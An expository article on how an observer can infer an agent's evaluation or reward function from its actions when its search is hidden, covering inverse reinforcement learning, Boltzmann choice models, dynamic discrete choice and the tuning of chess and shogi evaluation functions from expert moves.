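# Inferring an agent's evaluation function from its actions when its planning is hidden

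## What the observer sees and what it must infer

A planning agent looks some way ahead, scores the situations it could reach, and chooses an action by comparing the scores. The rule that produces the scores is the agent's evaluation function. An observer sees only the agent's actions and has to infer the planning and the scores from them. Psychologists face this problem when they study how people play games or cross roads. AI safety researchers face it in value learning, one proposal for making AI systems act in people's interest, when the system has to infer people's wants from their actions.

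Chess is a familiar example. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes how human players calculate. They follow several variations move by move until the position is quiet, with no exchange of pieces half finished. They then judge the final positions and choose the line that ends best for them, assuming the opponent will try to spoil it. Shannon offered a crude formula for judging a position. It counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, subtracts the opponent's total, and adjusts for factors such as weak pawns and freedom of movement. Players need a shortcut like this because nobody can calculate to the end of the game. Assuming about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves, Shannon put the number of variations from the opening position at 10<sup>120</sup>. Players therefore stop calculating at some point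 and use the score to estimate how the rest of the game would go.

How far ahead a chess player looks can change which move they choose. Suppose a queen can take a pawn that another pawn protects. A player who looks one move ahead sees a gain of 1, while a player who also considers the reply sees that the queen will be captured, for a net loss of 8. Both score positions with the same formula. A spectator who sees the queen take the pawn can't tell from that move alone why the player chose it. The player may not have considered the reply, may have considered it but rate a pawn at least as highly as a queen, or may have looked further ahead and found a reason for the sacrifice.

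### The terms

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the position of the pieces and whose turn it is in a board game. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and a *transition* is the step to the next state. The probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ is written $P(s'|s,a)$. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a car, where the states are its possible locations and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and the transitions follow from how the car moves. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. An observer with an unlimited record of what the agent does in every state would know its policy.

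The *reward function* $R$ describes what the agent is ultimately trying to accumulate. In the standard form, given in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), the agent receives a reward at each step and its total is $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, where a discount rate $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the study of how to infer $R$ from behaviour.

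The *evaluation function*, written $V$ or $f$, instead scores a state at the point where the search stops. In chess, the reward arrives only at the end of the game, for a win or a draw, while the evaluation function counts pieces throughout because they help a player win. An evaluation function may be only a rough estimate of future reward, unlike the textbook "value function", which is the exact reward to expect from a state under a given policy. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) fitted an evaluation function to people playing a four-in-a-row game on a board of 36 squares. The function counts certain patterns of pieces and multiplies each count by a weight, so it is approximate but quick to compute.

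A *planner* is the procedure that turns a reward or evaluation function into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define it as a map from reward functions to policies that contains all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias. Search is one kind of planner. Its *depth* is the number of steps it looks ahead, and its *budget* is the amount of computation it uses before acting. A *roll-out* is one imagined sequence of actions from the current state to some end point. The *planning run* is the full series of roll-outs the agent imagined before one real action, including their order and where each one stopped. Search then carries the scores at the ends of the roll-outs back towards the present, and the resulting score for a state or an action is its *backed-up value*.

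### One action, two readings

An observer who sees only an agent's actions cannot ignore its search, as a small example shows. An agent must choose between actions L and R. Action L leads to a state that its evaluation function scores at 3, and the best state it could move to from there scores 4. Action R leads to a state that scores 2, and the best state it could move to from there scores 9. There is no opponent, no randomness and no reward along the way.

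| Action | Score of the state it leads to | Best score one step further on |
|---|---|---|
| L | 3 | 4 |
| R | 2 | 9 |

A planner that looks one step ahead compares 3 with 2 and picks L, while one that looks two steps ahead compares 4 with 9 and picks R.

The observer, who has none of these numbers, sees the agent take R. Write $s_L$ and $s_R$ for the two states the actions lead to, and $s_L'$ and $s_R'$ for the best states beyond them. If the agent looked one step ahead, its choice shows that

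$$V(s_R) \ge V(s_L).$$

If it looked two steps ahead, its choice shows that

$$V(s_R') \ge V(s_L').$$

The two inequalities have no state in common. Here the agent looked two steps ahead, so the inequality about $s_R'$ and $s_L'$ is true (9 against 4), but the one about $s_R$ and $s_L$ is false (2 against 3). An observer who assumes a one-step search therefore draws a false conclusion, even though the agent made no mistake. An observer who knows that the depth was one or two, but not which, can conclude only that at least one of the inequalities holds, however many times the agent takes R at this fork.

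The observer also cannot see which continuations the agent considers within its search depth. Suppose the agent looks two steps ahead but skips some continuations. It overlooks the state that scores 9, and the best it finds beyond $s_R$ scores 1, so it compares 4 with 1 and takes L. An observer who knows the depth, and who assumes that a two-step search covers everything within two steps, would conclude that $s_L'$ scores at least as high as $s_R'$. People seem to search selectively too. The model of van Opheusden and colleagues abandons unpromising lines early and randomly overlooks some patterns on the board, and they found that it could not predict human moves well without these lapses of attention.

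The observer also cannot assume a typical planning depth. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) had people trace a path through all the "gems" on a grid, in puzzles that required planning from one to eight gems ahead. They compared the first attempts of 65 participants with eight simulated planners that differed only in depth. For each group of puzzles, the best match was the planner with the smallest depth that could solve them, so the same people looked further ahead when the puzzle required it. Estimates for chess also vary. The paper cites studies that put the average look-ahead of top players between 3.6 and 5.4 moves, and another that puts it at 13.8 for grandmasters. Part of the difficulty is that "depth" has no single definition. Eluchans and colleagues count gems, while van Opheusden and colleagues measure the length of the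 best line in the tree that their fitted model builds.

### From choices to probabilities

Inequalities are brittle evidence. Real agents vary, and a single slip can contradict everything the observer had worked out. Most methods therefore suppose that the agent usually takes the action with the higher backed-up value and sometimes does not. The usual formula for this is the softmax, or Boltzmann, rule:

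$$P(a|s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, and the sum runs over all available actions. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favors actions with higher $Q$. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large it almost always takes the action with the highest $Q$. The formula describes a *noisily optimal* agent when $Q$ is the true value, which unlimited planning would find, and a noisy, short-sighted agent when $Q$ is the backed-up value from a limited search.

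The observer then asks how probable the recorded actions would be if a candidate evaluation function were the right one. That probability is the *likelihood* of the candidate. For $n$ separate choices it is a product:

$$\mathcal{L}(V) = P(a_1|s_1,V) \times P(a_2|s_2,V) \times \dots \times P(a_n|s_n,V)$$

Candidates with a higher likelihood explain the record better. Loftin and Roberts (2015), in *A Proposal for Behavior Prediction via Estimating Agents’ Evaluation Functions*, give a practical reason for using the softmax rule in this product. Softmax gives every sequence of actions a nonzero probability, so the likelihood changes smoothly as the candidate changes, and a computer can improve the candidate in small steps. If the agent were assumed always to take the best action, each sequence would be either possible or impossible under a given candidate, and the likelihood would jump as the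 candidate changed.

Treating the agent's choices as probabilistic reduces the difficulty at the fork but does not remove it. With $\beta = 1$ and the agent's real scores, the probability of R is about 0.27 if the observer assumes a one-step search and above 0.99 if it assumes two steps. After ten choices of R in a row, the agent's real evaluation function has a likelihood of about 0.94 under the two-step assumption but only about two in a million under the one-step assumption. An observer who assumes one step and chooses a function by its likelihood will therefore reject the correct function, adopt one that ranks $s_R$ above $s_L$, and grow more confident in it as more such data arrives.

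### The problem stated

The observer has a list of state-action pairs $(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n)$ and knows the transitions. The aim is to find $V$. Behind each pair lies a planning run $\tau_i$, and the list leaves all of them out. The probability of an action is therefore a sum over the runs that could have come before it:

$$P(a|s,V) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau|s,V)\,P(a|\tau,s,V)$$

Loftin and Roberts give the closest published statement of this problem, in a workshop proposal they had not yet implemented. Their hypothetical agent runs a fixed number of fixed-length roll-outs, scores the last state of each with an evaluation function $f_\theta$, and credits that score to every action in the roll-out. An action's value is the average of its credits so far, and the agent uses these averages to guide the next roll-out. An observer who could see the planning run would know which states contributed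 to each average, and could estimate $f_\theta$ much more easily. But the run is hidden, and very many different runs could have produced the same action. Loftin and Roberts propose treating the runs as missing data.

The same gap appears when the unknown is a goal instead of a scoring rule. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents (2020)* describes an agent as a chain in which the goal and the current state shape the plan, the plan and the state determine the action, and the action changes the state. The goal affects the action only through the plan, which the observer never sees.

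The difficult factor in the sum above is $P(\tau|s,V)$, which describes how the agent searches and is not given by the list of actions. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) separates the forward problem, in which a planner and its settings produce behaviour, from the inverse problem of recovering the settings from behaviour. It notes that the inverse problem has no useful answer if the observer assumes nothing about the planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that several pairs of reward function and planning process can generate the same behaviour, so anyone inferring the reward has to assume something about how the person plans.

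Treating transitions as known also assumes that the observer knows how the world responds to actions and that the agent believes roughly the same. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they like walking. An agent's mistaken beliefs can distort the inferred scores even when the observer models the agent's search exactly.

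### Three aims

How much of $V$ an observer needs depends on the observer's purpose. Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses of IRL. When the purpose is imitation, it hardly matters whether the inferred reward function matches the demonstrator's real intentions, as long as it helps the observer imitate them. When the purpose is to understand someone's preferences, an accurate match is the goal. Helping the agent falls between these two uses and needs separate treatment.

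*Predicting* the agent's actions is the least demanding goal. Loftin and Roberts want only predictions, and they accept that the function they learn may not be the one the agent uses. The model of van Opheusden and colleagues predicted 40.8% of the moves held out from fitting, far above chance. Prediction can improve while the inferred reward stays much the same. When Kim and colleagues let foresight vary from state to state, their accuracy in predicting people crossing a simulated road rose from 0.549 to 0.647, though the reward they inferred was consistent with the one from the standard method. At the fork, both readings of R predict that the agent will take R again. But if the agent has time to look only one step ahead, it will take L, while an observer who had assumed a one-step search all along will still expect R.

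To help the agent, an observer must know what it wanted and where its search fell short. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with a maze that contains a blue star and an orange one. When both are easy to find, the agent goes to the orange star. When the route to the orange star is harder to find, but not longer, it goes to the blue one. A helper who concluded from this second choice that the agent preferred the blue star would lead it there. A helper who recognised that the agent's search was limited could hint that it should go right at the start, which would give it a chance of reaching the orange star. This helper would need to know which star the agent prefers, but not the exact score it gives each. Paul Christiano discusses AI systems that should make better decisions than the people they learn from. He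 writes that a perfectly accurate model of what people do leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". He argues that the main part of the work is modelling human mistakes, because that model determines which parts of people's behaviour the system should keep and which it should discard.

*Learning what the agent values* is the hardest aim, because the answer has to hold in situations the agent never faced, and perhaps when used by a machine that plans much better than the agent does. Accurate predictions are weak evidence that an observer has learned those values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who concludes that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. An observer who understands the goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how the person plans would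 reduce that to below 99%. Choosing between the two observers by accuracy would then favour the wrong account of what the person wants.

Researchers have dealt with hidden planning in several ways. Most work in IRL does not model the search and treats the agent as optimal apart from random error. Some researchers assume they know how the agent searches and fit the evaluation function on that assumption. Others average over the searches the agent might have run, or estimate how far it looked ahead along with its evaluation function. Still others accept that many evaluation functions fit the same actions, and report the whole set.

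## Treating the agent as optimal apart from random error

The main argument for leaving the search out of the model is that agents that plan well choose the same actions however they plan. An experienced taxi driver may find the best route by comparing several on a mental map, by remembering yesterday's trip, or out of habit, and an observer learns the same thing about what the driver wants in each case. At the fork between L and R, a two-step search finds everything relevant if nothing of interest lies further on. An observer who assumes perfect planning then interprets the choice of R correctly, without knowing how far ahead the agent looked.

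Treating the agent as optimal apart from random error leaves both the search and the evaluation function out of the observer's model. A planner that could follow every possible sequence of actions to its end would not need a rough score for each state, because the reward function $R$ and the transitions already determine what the state is worth. The observer therefore infers $R$ and uses it to compute exact values, though the agent may never have represented anything like them.

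### Which rewards make a policy optimal

IRL entered machine learning with Ng and Russell (2000), whose *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts by describing every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose reward depends only on the state, and write the rewards of all the states as a column $R$. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy. A state is worth its own reward plus the discounted worth of what follows, so $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, and therefore $V = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every state $i$ and every alternative action $a$,

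$$\big(P_\pi(i) - P_a(i)\big)\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0.$$

Here $P_\pi(i)$ and $P_a(i)$ are the probabilities of each next state after the agent's usual action and after the alternative. The condition requires the usual action to lead to states worth at least as much, on average, as those the alternative leads to. It depends on the transitions, the policy and the reward, but not on how the agent found its policy.

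A constant reward always passes this test. If every state has reward $c$, every state is worth $c/(1-\gamma)$, so both actions lead to states of equal value and the difference is exactly zero. Any behaviour could therefore come from an agent that cares about nothing. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the all-zero reward degenerate for this reason, and show that when some reward makes the policy strictly better than its rivals, infinitely many do.

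Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose among the candidates. Their method looks for the reward function with the largest gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, summed over all states. It also caps the size of each reward and penalises their total size, which favours functions that are zero in most states. This gives a linear program that can be solved efficiently. But nothing in the agent's behaviour supports the preference for large gaps.

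### Making room for mistakes

The condition also leaves no room for slips. A driver who takes two different routes on the same trip must, if optimal, be exactly indifferent between them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single best path with a probability for every path. They describe a path $\zeta$ by a list of counts $f_\zeta$, such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta^\top f_\zeta$. The model has to reproduce the average counts in the recorded trips, $\tilde f$. Many probability distributions do so, and Ziebart and colleagues pick the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. It has the form

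$$P(\zeta|\theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by $e$.

To fit the weights, the observer maximises the average log-likelihood $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ of the recorded paths. Its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, is a difference between two sets of counts:

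$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta|\theta)\,f_\zeta .$$

If recorded trips average six miles of interstate and the current model predicts four, fitting raises the weight on interstate miles. It stops when the recorded and predicted averages match. When each action's outcome is certain, the likelihood has no false local maxima where fitting could get stuck, and the calculation can work backwards from the destination instead of listing every path.

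If the driver's real reward is a weighted sum of the same features, a learner whose feature counts match the driver's earns the same total reward, whatever the real weights are. This holds whether the driver planned well or badly, so an observer who only wants to do as well as the driver can ignore the driver's search.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 trips held out for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, against 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. Taxi drivers know their city, which favours the assumption that they plan well. The researchers also discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too cyclic, and some of the cyclic trips may have been badly planned. A later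 version, maximum causal entropy IRL, correctly handles actions whose outcomes are uncertain. It was the most popular form of IRL by 2022, according to Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the randomness into single actions instead of whole paths. They compute the likelihood of the recorded actions from the softmax rule, taking $Q$ to be the value of an action to an agent that acts optimally afterwards, and multiply it by a prior probability for each reward function:

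$$P(R\,|\,\text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(R)\,P(\text{actions}\,|\,R)$$

Here $\beta$ measures the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. The result is a probability distribution over reward functions, which preserves the ambiguity that Ng and Russell removed with a heuristic. When the evidence fits several reward functions equally well, their relative probabilities depend on the prior. For a task with a few goals, a suitable prior might assign almost no reward to most states.

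The two models can assign different probabilities to the same routes. Ziebart and colleagues describe a trip with three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model splits the probability equally at the first junction, so the route with its own first turn gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. If drivers used all three routes equally often, an observer using the action-by-action model would wrongly infer that they preferred some routes to others.

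### The same formula in psychology and economics

Cognitive scientists arrived at this model while studying how people interpret each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. The animations paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with the probabilities from a Bayesian observer model, which assumes that the dot takes efficient routes, with softmax noise. In one maze, a gap in the wall gave a short cut to goal B. When the dot went around the wall instead, participants rated B less likely, and the model also gave B a lower probability.

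A detour is harder to explain if the dot has one fixed goal, because the model can then attribute it only to a low $\beta$, meaning a generally erratic agent. Baker and colleagues therefore tried versions in which the goal could change on the way or the agent might have an errand to run first, and the changing-goal version best matched the ratings in this experiment. All of the versions assume that the agent knows the whole maze, so none includes an agent that failed to notice the gap. The experiment also supports the view that observers read actions as roughly efficient, which they might do even if the people they watch plan quite differently.

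Economists call this model dynamic discrete choice. Its best-known subject is Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) used ten years of monthly records to estimate the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions to keep or replace each engine optimal. Some of these costs, such as the goodwill a company loses when a bus breaks down, don't appear in its accounts. Rust started with a guess at the costs, solved for the best replacement rule given those costs, calculated how probable the records were under that rule, and then improved the guess.

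Mileage alone could not explain the decisions. Zurcher replaced engines after about 216,000 miles on average, but he replaced some before 85,000 and others lasted beyond 385,000. Iskhakov points out in course notes on the model that Zurcher also saw much that the data leave out. Economists represent this missing information by adding a random term $\varepsilon_a$ to the value of each action. The decision-maker knows these terms, which the analyst does not, and picks the action with the highest total.

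If the random terms added to the actions' values are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below $x$ is $e^{-e^{-x}}$, the agent's choice probabilities follow the softmax rule exactly. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) gives the derivation. The probability that several actions' totals of value plus random term all fall below $x$ is the product of their separate probabilities, and multiplying these adds their exponents. The resulting sum of exponentials becomes the denominator of the softmax rule.

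So the same formula has two readings. In one, the agent makes mistakes. In the other, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes it, the agent behaves optimally given the random terms, and the randomness reflects only what the analyst doesn't know. Both readings predict the same choices, but they imply different ways to help the agent. If Zurcher replaces an engine at 120,000 miles, a helper who thinks this was a mistake will try to prevent another. On Rust's reading, Zurcher may have replaced the engine because he heard something wrong with it.

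### The case for the simple model

Treating the agent as optimal apart from random error has several advantages. Ramachandran and Amir write that "we will not specify the algorithm" the agent uses, and regard this as a gain in generality. They assume only that the agent tries to maximise its total reward and that its policy stays the same over time. An observer who models the agent's search has to specify its depth, order and stopping rule, and can be wrong about each. The simpler model uses one free parameter for all departures from the best action, and observers can fit the model to a city's road network.

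The approach can also work when the agent is somewhat imperfect. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated agents that fell short of optimal, including one that maximised reward over only the next $k$ steps. Their estimates came closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. But they set $k$ just below the full length of the task, so this agent was barely short-sighted. The result suggests that the method works for near-experts, but leaves open how well it works when the agent's search stops early. Rust also appeals to expertise, since Zurcher had more than 20 years of experience and an incentive to do well in order to keep his job.

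### Equal stakes, unequal difficulty

A Boltzmann model ties the chance of an error to how much value the agent loses by making it. Jacob and colleagues object that the probability of an action under this model depends on the action's true value and not on how much work it takes to find that value.

Suppose a chess player who cares only about material meets two positions many times. In each, one move wins a rook, worth 5, and another wins a pawn, worth 1. In the easy position, the player can capture the rook immediately. In the hard one, winning it takes a forced sequence five moves long. Choosing the pawn costs 4 points in both positions, so with $\beta = 1$ the model predicts that the player wins the rook 98% of the time in both. Suppose the player instead wins it 98% of the time in the easy position and 30% of the time in the hard one.

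An observer who holds the piece values fixed and fits a single $\beta$ gets about 0.14. The model then predicts 64% in both positions, which is wrong for both. An observer who keeps $\beta$ at 1 and lets the values vary fits the data perfectly, but concludes that the player prefers the pawn by about 0.85 points in the second position, when in fact the player failed to see five moves ahead.

No amount of random noise fixes this. Under the softmax rule the best action is always the most likely one, except at $\beta = 0$, where all actions are equally likely. But a player who cannot see the combination picks the worse move most of the time. The economists' random terms don't help either in their standard form, because the model draws them afresh at every decision, while a player who misses the combination once will probably miss it again.

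Defenders usually respond by letting the error rate vary. Ramachandran and Amir already attach $\beta$ to the individual agent, so a beginner can have a lower value than a master. But a single value per player can't represent someone who finds some positions easy and others hard, and it may not reveal differences in search between players either. Jacob and colleagues simulated maze-walkers that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead and fitted a Boltzmann model to them. The fitted $\beta$ did not differ significantly between the groups. The test was hard for the Boltzmann model because the walkers searched exactly as the researchers' rival model assumes.

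Others let $\beta$ depend on the situation. Jacob and colleagues cite Beliaev and colleagues (2022), who predict it from the current state or the agent's past actions. If the chess player had found the combination in the hard position 70 times in 100, a $\beta$ of about 1 in the easy position and 0.21 in the hard one would fit both records without changing the piece values. But at 30 in 100, $\beta$ in the hard position would have to be negative, which describes a player who seeks out losses.

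Behaviour reveals only the product of $\beta$ and the values. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* fixes the noise level at 1, as is usual, and measures rewards in those units. This is a harmless rescaling if $\beta$ is the same throughout. If $\beta$ can take any positive value in each position, the observer can still tell which of two moves the player prefers, but not how strongly. The observer can recover the strength by tying $\beta$ to something measurable, such as the number of legal moves or the length of the winning line. But what makes a position hard depends on how the player searches, so choosing that measure already requires some view of the search.

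## Assuming a known search and fitting the evaluation through it

A chess program scores positions with an evaluation function. To set the function's weights, game programmers used records of expert games, which show the moves strong players prefer. They ran their program's search on positions from those games and adjusted the weights until the search picked the expert's move as often as possible. Because they already had a search, they did not need a separate measure of how hard a position is.

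Assuming a known search removes the sum over hidden planning runs. For any given weights, the program's search visits a fixed set of positions and returns a fixed move, so one run that the observer can inspect replaces all the runs the expert might have gone through. The observer then looks for weights that make the search return the recorded move. Most people who used this method wanted stronger programs, and they judged the results by games won.

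### Learning from the expert's move

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reports that he consulted some of the best checkers players in the world and found them "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words". His program used their recorded moves instead. For each feature of the board, such as the number of squares a player can move to, it counted how often an alternative scored higher on that feature than the move the expert chose, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Automated Tuning*.

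Thomas Nitsche brought the idea to chess in 1982. *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search* (Hoki and Kaneko, 2014) describes the basic aim, which is to find weights for which few alternatives score at least as high as the expert's move when the program looks one ply (one move by one player) ahead. But the number of such alternatives stays constant under most small changes to the weights and then jumps, so it doesn't show which way to adjust them. In 1985 Tony Marsland replaced this count with a continuous penalty, the square of the amount by which an alternative outscores the expert's move, though without reporting results from a practical chess program.

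A move can leave an exchange of pieces half finished, so the developers of Deep Thought, the forerunner of the chess computer Deep Blue, searched on from each move and compared the positions where those searches ended instead of the positions right after the moves. They fitted the weights by least squares to the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games, as Gomboc, Marsland and Buro (2004) report in *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*. The developers of the checkers program Chinook tried this approach in 1990 but got nothing as good as their hand-tuned weights. Anantharaman (1997) tuned a software version of Deep Thought for agreement with masters' moves, and it gained 34 rating points over its best earlier evaluation function.

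Gerald Tesauro, working on backgammon, explained why a learner should use experts' choices instead of scores. Experts rarely think in absolute scores, and few would have the patience to score every bad alternative, but they choose between moves all the time. In Tesauro's *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1988), a neural network receives two positions and learns which one the expert prefers. The network has two matching halves, each of which reduces one position to a single number, and the output depends on those two numbers. This rules out circular preferences and makes each half an evaluation function, although nobody gave the network a score.

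The training data came from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. On the largest and hardest class of test positions, the network picked Tesauro's move 65% of the time, against 58% for an earlier network that had learned from scores. It used about 300 weights, compared with 8,000 in the earlier one. This system did not search. In 2001 Tesauro adapted the method to chess, comparing positions at the ends of searches as the Deep Thought team had done. An S-shaped curve capped the penalty for each comparison, so that one badly misjudged move could not dominate the total.

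### Minimax Tree Optimization

The most thorough version of the idea comes from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Kunihito Hoki described the learning method of the shogi program Bonanza in *Optimal control of minimax search results to learn positional evaluation* (2006). The method adjusted more than ten thousand weights to fit about sixty thousand game records, and Bonanza won the World Computer Shogi Championship that year. Hoki and Kaneko later developed it into Minimax Tree Optimization. Minimax is the rule such programs use to carry scores back through a search, assuming that each player picks the move that is best for them.

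Write the evaluation function as a weighted sum of features, $V_w(s)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s)$. Let $a^*$ be the expert's move in position $s$, and let $Q_w(s,a)$ be the backed-up value of move $a$ when the program searches with weights $w$. The main part of the objective, which the method tries to make small, is

$$J(w)=\sum_{s}\;\sum_{a\neq a^*} T\big(Q_w(s,a^*)-Q_w(s,a)\big),\qquad T(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{kx}}.$$

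Each term compares the expert's move with one alternative. The term is close to 0 if the search scores the expert's move much higher, one half if the two moves tie, and close to 1 if the search scores the alternative much higher. The constant $k$ sets how sharply the term changes between these extremes. With the values Hoki and Kaneko used, an alternative that comes out a pawn behind the expert's move adds about 0.03 to the total, and one that comes out a pawn ahead adds about 0.97. The sum is therefore a smooth approximation to the number of alternatives that the search scores above the expert's move. $T$ is also the probability that the softmax rule, with $\beta=k$, gives to the alternative when only those two moves are available. The model therefore allows for mistakes, as the Boltzmann model does, but their probabilities depend on the values that a limited search finds instead of the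 true ones.

To improve the weights, the method needs to know how $J$ responds to each of them. The line of play in which both sides make their best moves after $a$ is the *principal variation*. Call its last position, or leaf, $\ell_a$. Minimax passes the score of this leaf back unchanged, so $Q_w(s,a)=V_w(\ell_a)$, and the rest of the search tree drops out of the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}\approx\sum_{s}\sum_{a\neq a^*} T'\big(V_w(\ell_{a^*})-V_w(\ell_a)\big)\,\big(\phi_i(\ell_{a^*})-\phi_i(\ell_a)\big).$$

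Suppose the player ends up one knight better off in the line after the expert's move than in the line after an alternative. The slope $T'$ is negative, so raising the weight of a knight lowers $J$. The slope is steepest where the two moves score almost the same and close to zero where their scores are far apart, so close decisions influence the fit most.

The formula is only approximate because the leaf can change when the weights do. Suppose a player can capture either a bishop or a silver general, and the silver general has a weight of 477. The gain is the larger of the two weights, so it stays at 477 while the bishop's weight is below 477 and rises with the bishop's weight after that. Where the two captures tie, the graph of the gain has a corner and no single slope. Hoki and Kaneko prove that the minimax value of a fixed tree is continuous, and their plots of the objective show corners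 at such ties. Some pruning shortcuts can cause jumps, because they drop different lines of play as the weights change.

$J$ also depends on the scale of the weights, even though multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the program's moves unchanged. If the search already ranks most pairs of moves correctly, larger weights push more terms towards 0, so $J$ improves but the play does not. Hoki and Kaneko saw this when they applied Tesauro's later method to shogi. The search ranked 94% of the pairs correctly, and the piece values kept growing in the same proportions. If the search ranked every pair wrongly, the weights would instead shrink to zero, where all positions tie. Zero weights correspond to the all-zero reward, which makes any policy optimal. The Deep Thought team had met a milder form of the problem, in which the scores of good and bad moves drew closer together during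 tuning.

Hoki's 2006 method therefore added a constraint to rule out the all-zero solution. In Minimax Tree Optimization, the values of the 13 types of piece must add up to 6,500. The other weights carry a penalty proportional to their size, which keeps rare patterns from getting large weights based on a few games. With the penalty, 96.3% of the weights were exactly zero. Without it, agreement with the training games kept rising while agreement with new games fell.

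The procedure alternates between searching and updating:

1. Search every legal move in every training position with the current weights, and record the leaf of each principal variation.
2. Hold those leaves fixed and compute the gradient.
3. Move each weight by at most one unit in the direction that lowers the objective. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 32 times, then search again.

The steps have to be small enough that most of the recorded leaves stay correct between searches. They have a fixed size because the gradients for common and rare features differ by a factor of more than ten million. Rust's estimation of the bus company's costs also worked in rounds, but each of those rounds solved for perfect planning, while each round here runs a shallow search.

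Hoki and Kaneko trained on 47,566 games, which supplied about 4.5 million expert moves and 368 million comparisons. Their features covered the pieces and the positions of a king with one other piece, both kings with one other piece, and a king with two other pieces. The last group alone had more than 44 million weights. The training search looked one ply ahead and then followed captures until the position was quiet. Even so, 200 training rounds took about a week on a workstation.

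On roughly 103,000 moves from games held out of training, the program picked the expert's move 37% of the time. The improvement showed much more clearly in its play. A version with only the first two groups of features went from winning 11.2% of its games against a largely hand-tuned program to winning 59.4%. The version with all the features won about 80% of its games against one without the largest group. Bonanza won the world championship again in 2013 using the new method. By then, no program with a conventional handcrafted evaluation function had reached the top five for five years.

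### Learning from a program's scores

An observer who sees scores as well as moves has a much easier task. David, Koppel and Netanyahu (2017), in *Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions*, set out to reverse engineer the evaluation function of Falcon, a grandmaster-strength chess program. They describe their approach as duplicating an expert by observing only its performance, but their learner observed Falcon's numerical score for each position.

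The researchers took one position from each of 10,000 grandmaster games and reserved half for testing. They had Falcon search each position two plies deep and stored its score. They generated 1,000 random sets of weights, each encoded as a string of 230 bits. In every generation, the sets whose scores came closest to Falcon's were the most likely to be recombined into new sets, with occasional random changes. After 300 generations, which took less than eight minutes, the best set's scores differed from Falcon's by an average of 0.3 pawns on the test positions. In 1,000 games against Falcon, the evolved program took 54.5% of the points, although its evaluation function had fewer than 40 parameters and Falcon's had more than 100.

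A move shows only that the expert preferred one option to the others, while a score also shows by how much and fixes the scale of the whole function. With scores, the learner can therefore correct its weights one position at a time without a theory of how the expert turns scores into choices. This means the success with Falcon is no evidence that moves alone would have been enough. The evolved program also used the same search techniques as Falcon, an advantage nobody has when learning from a person.

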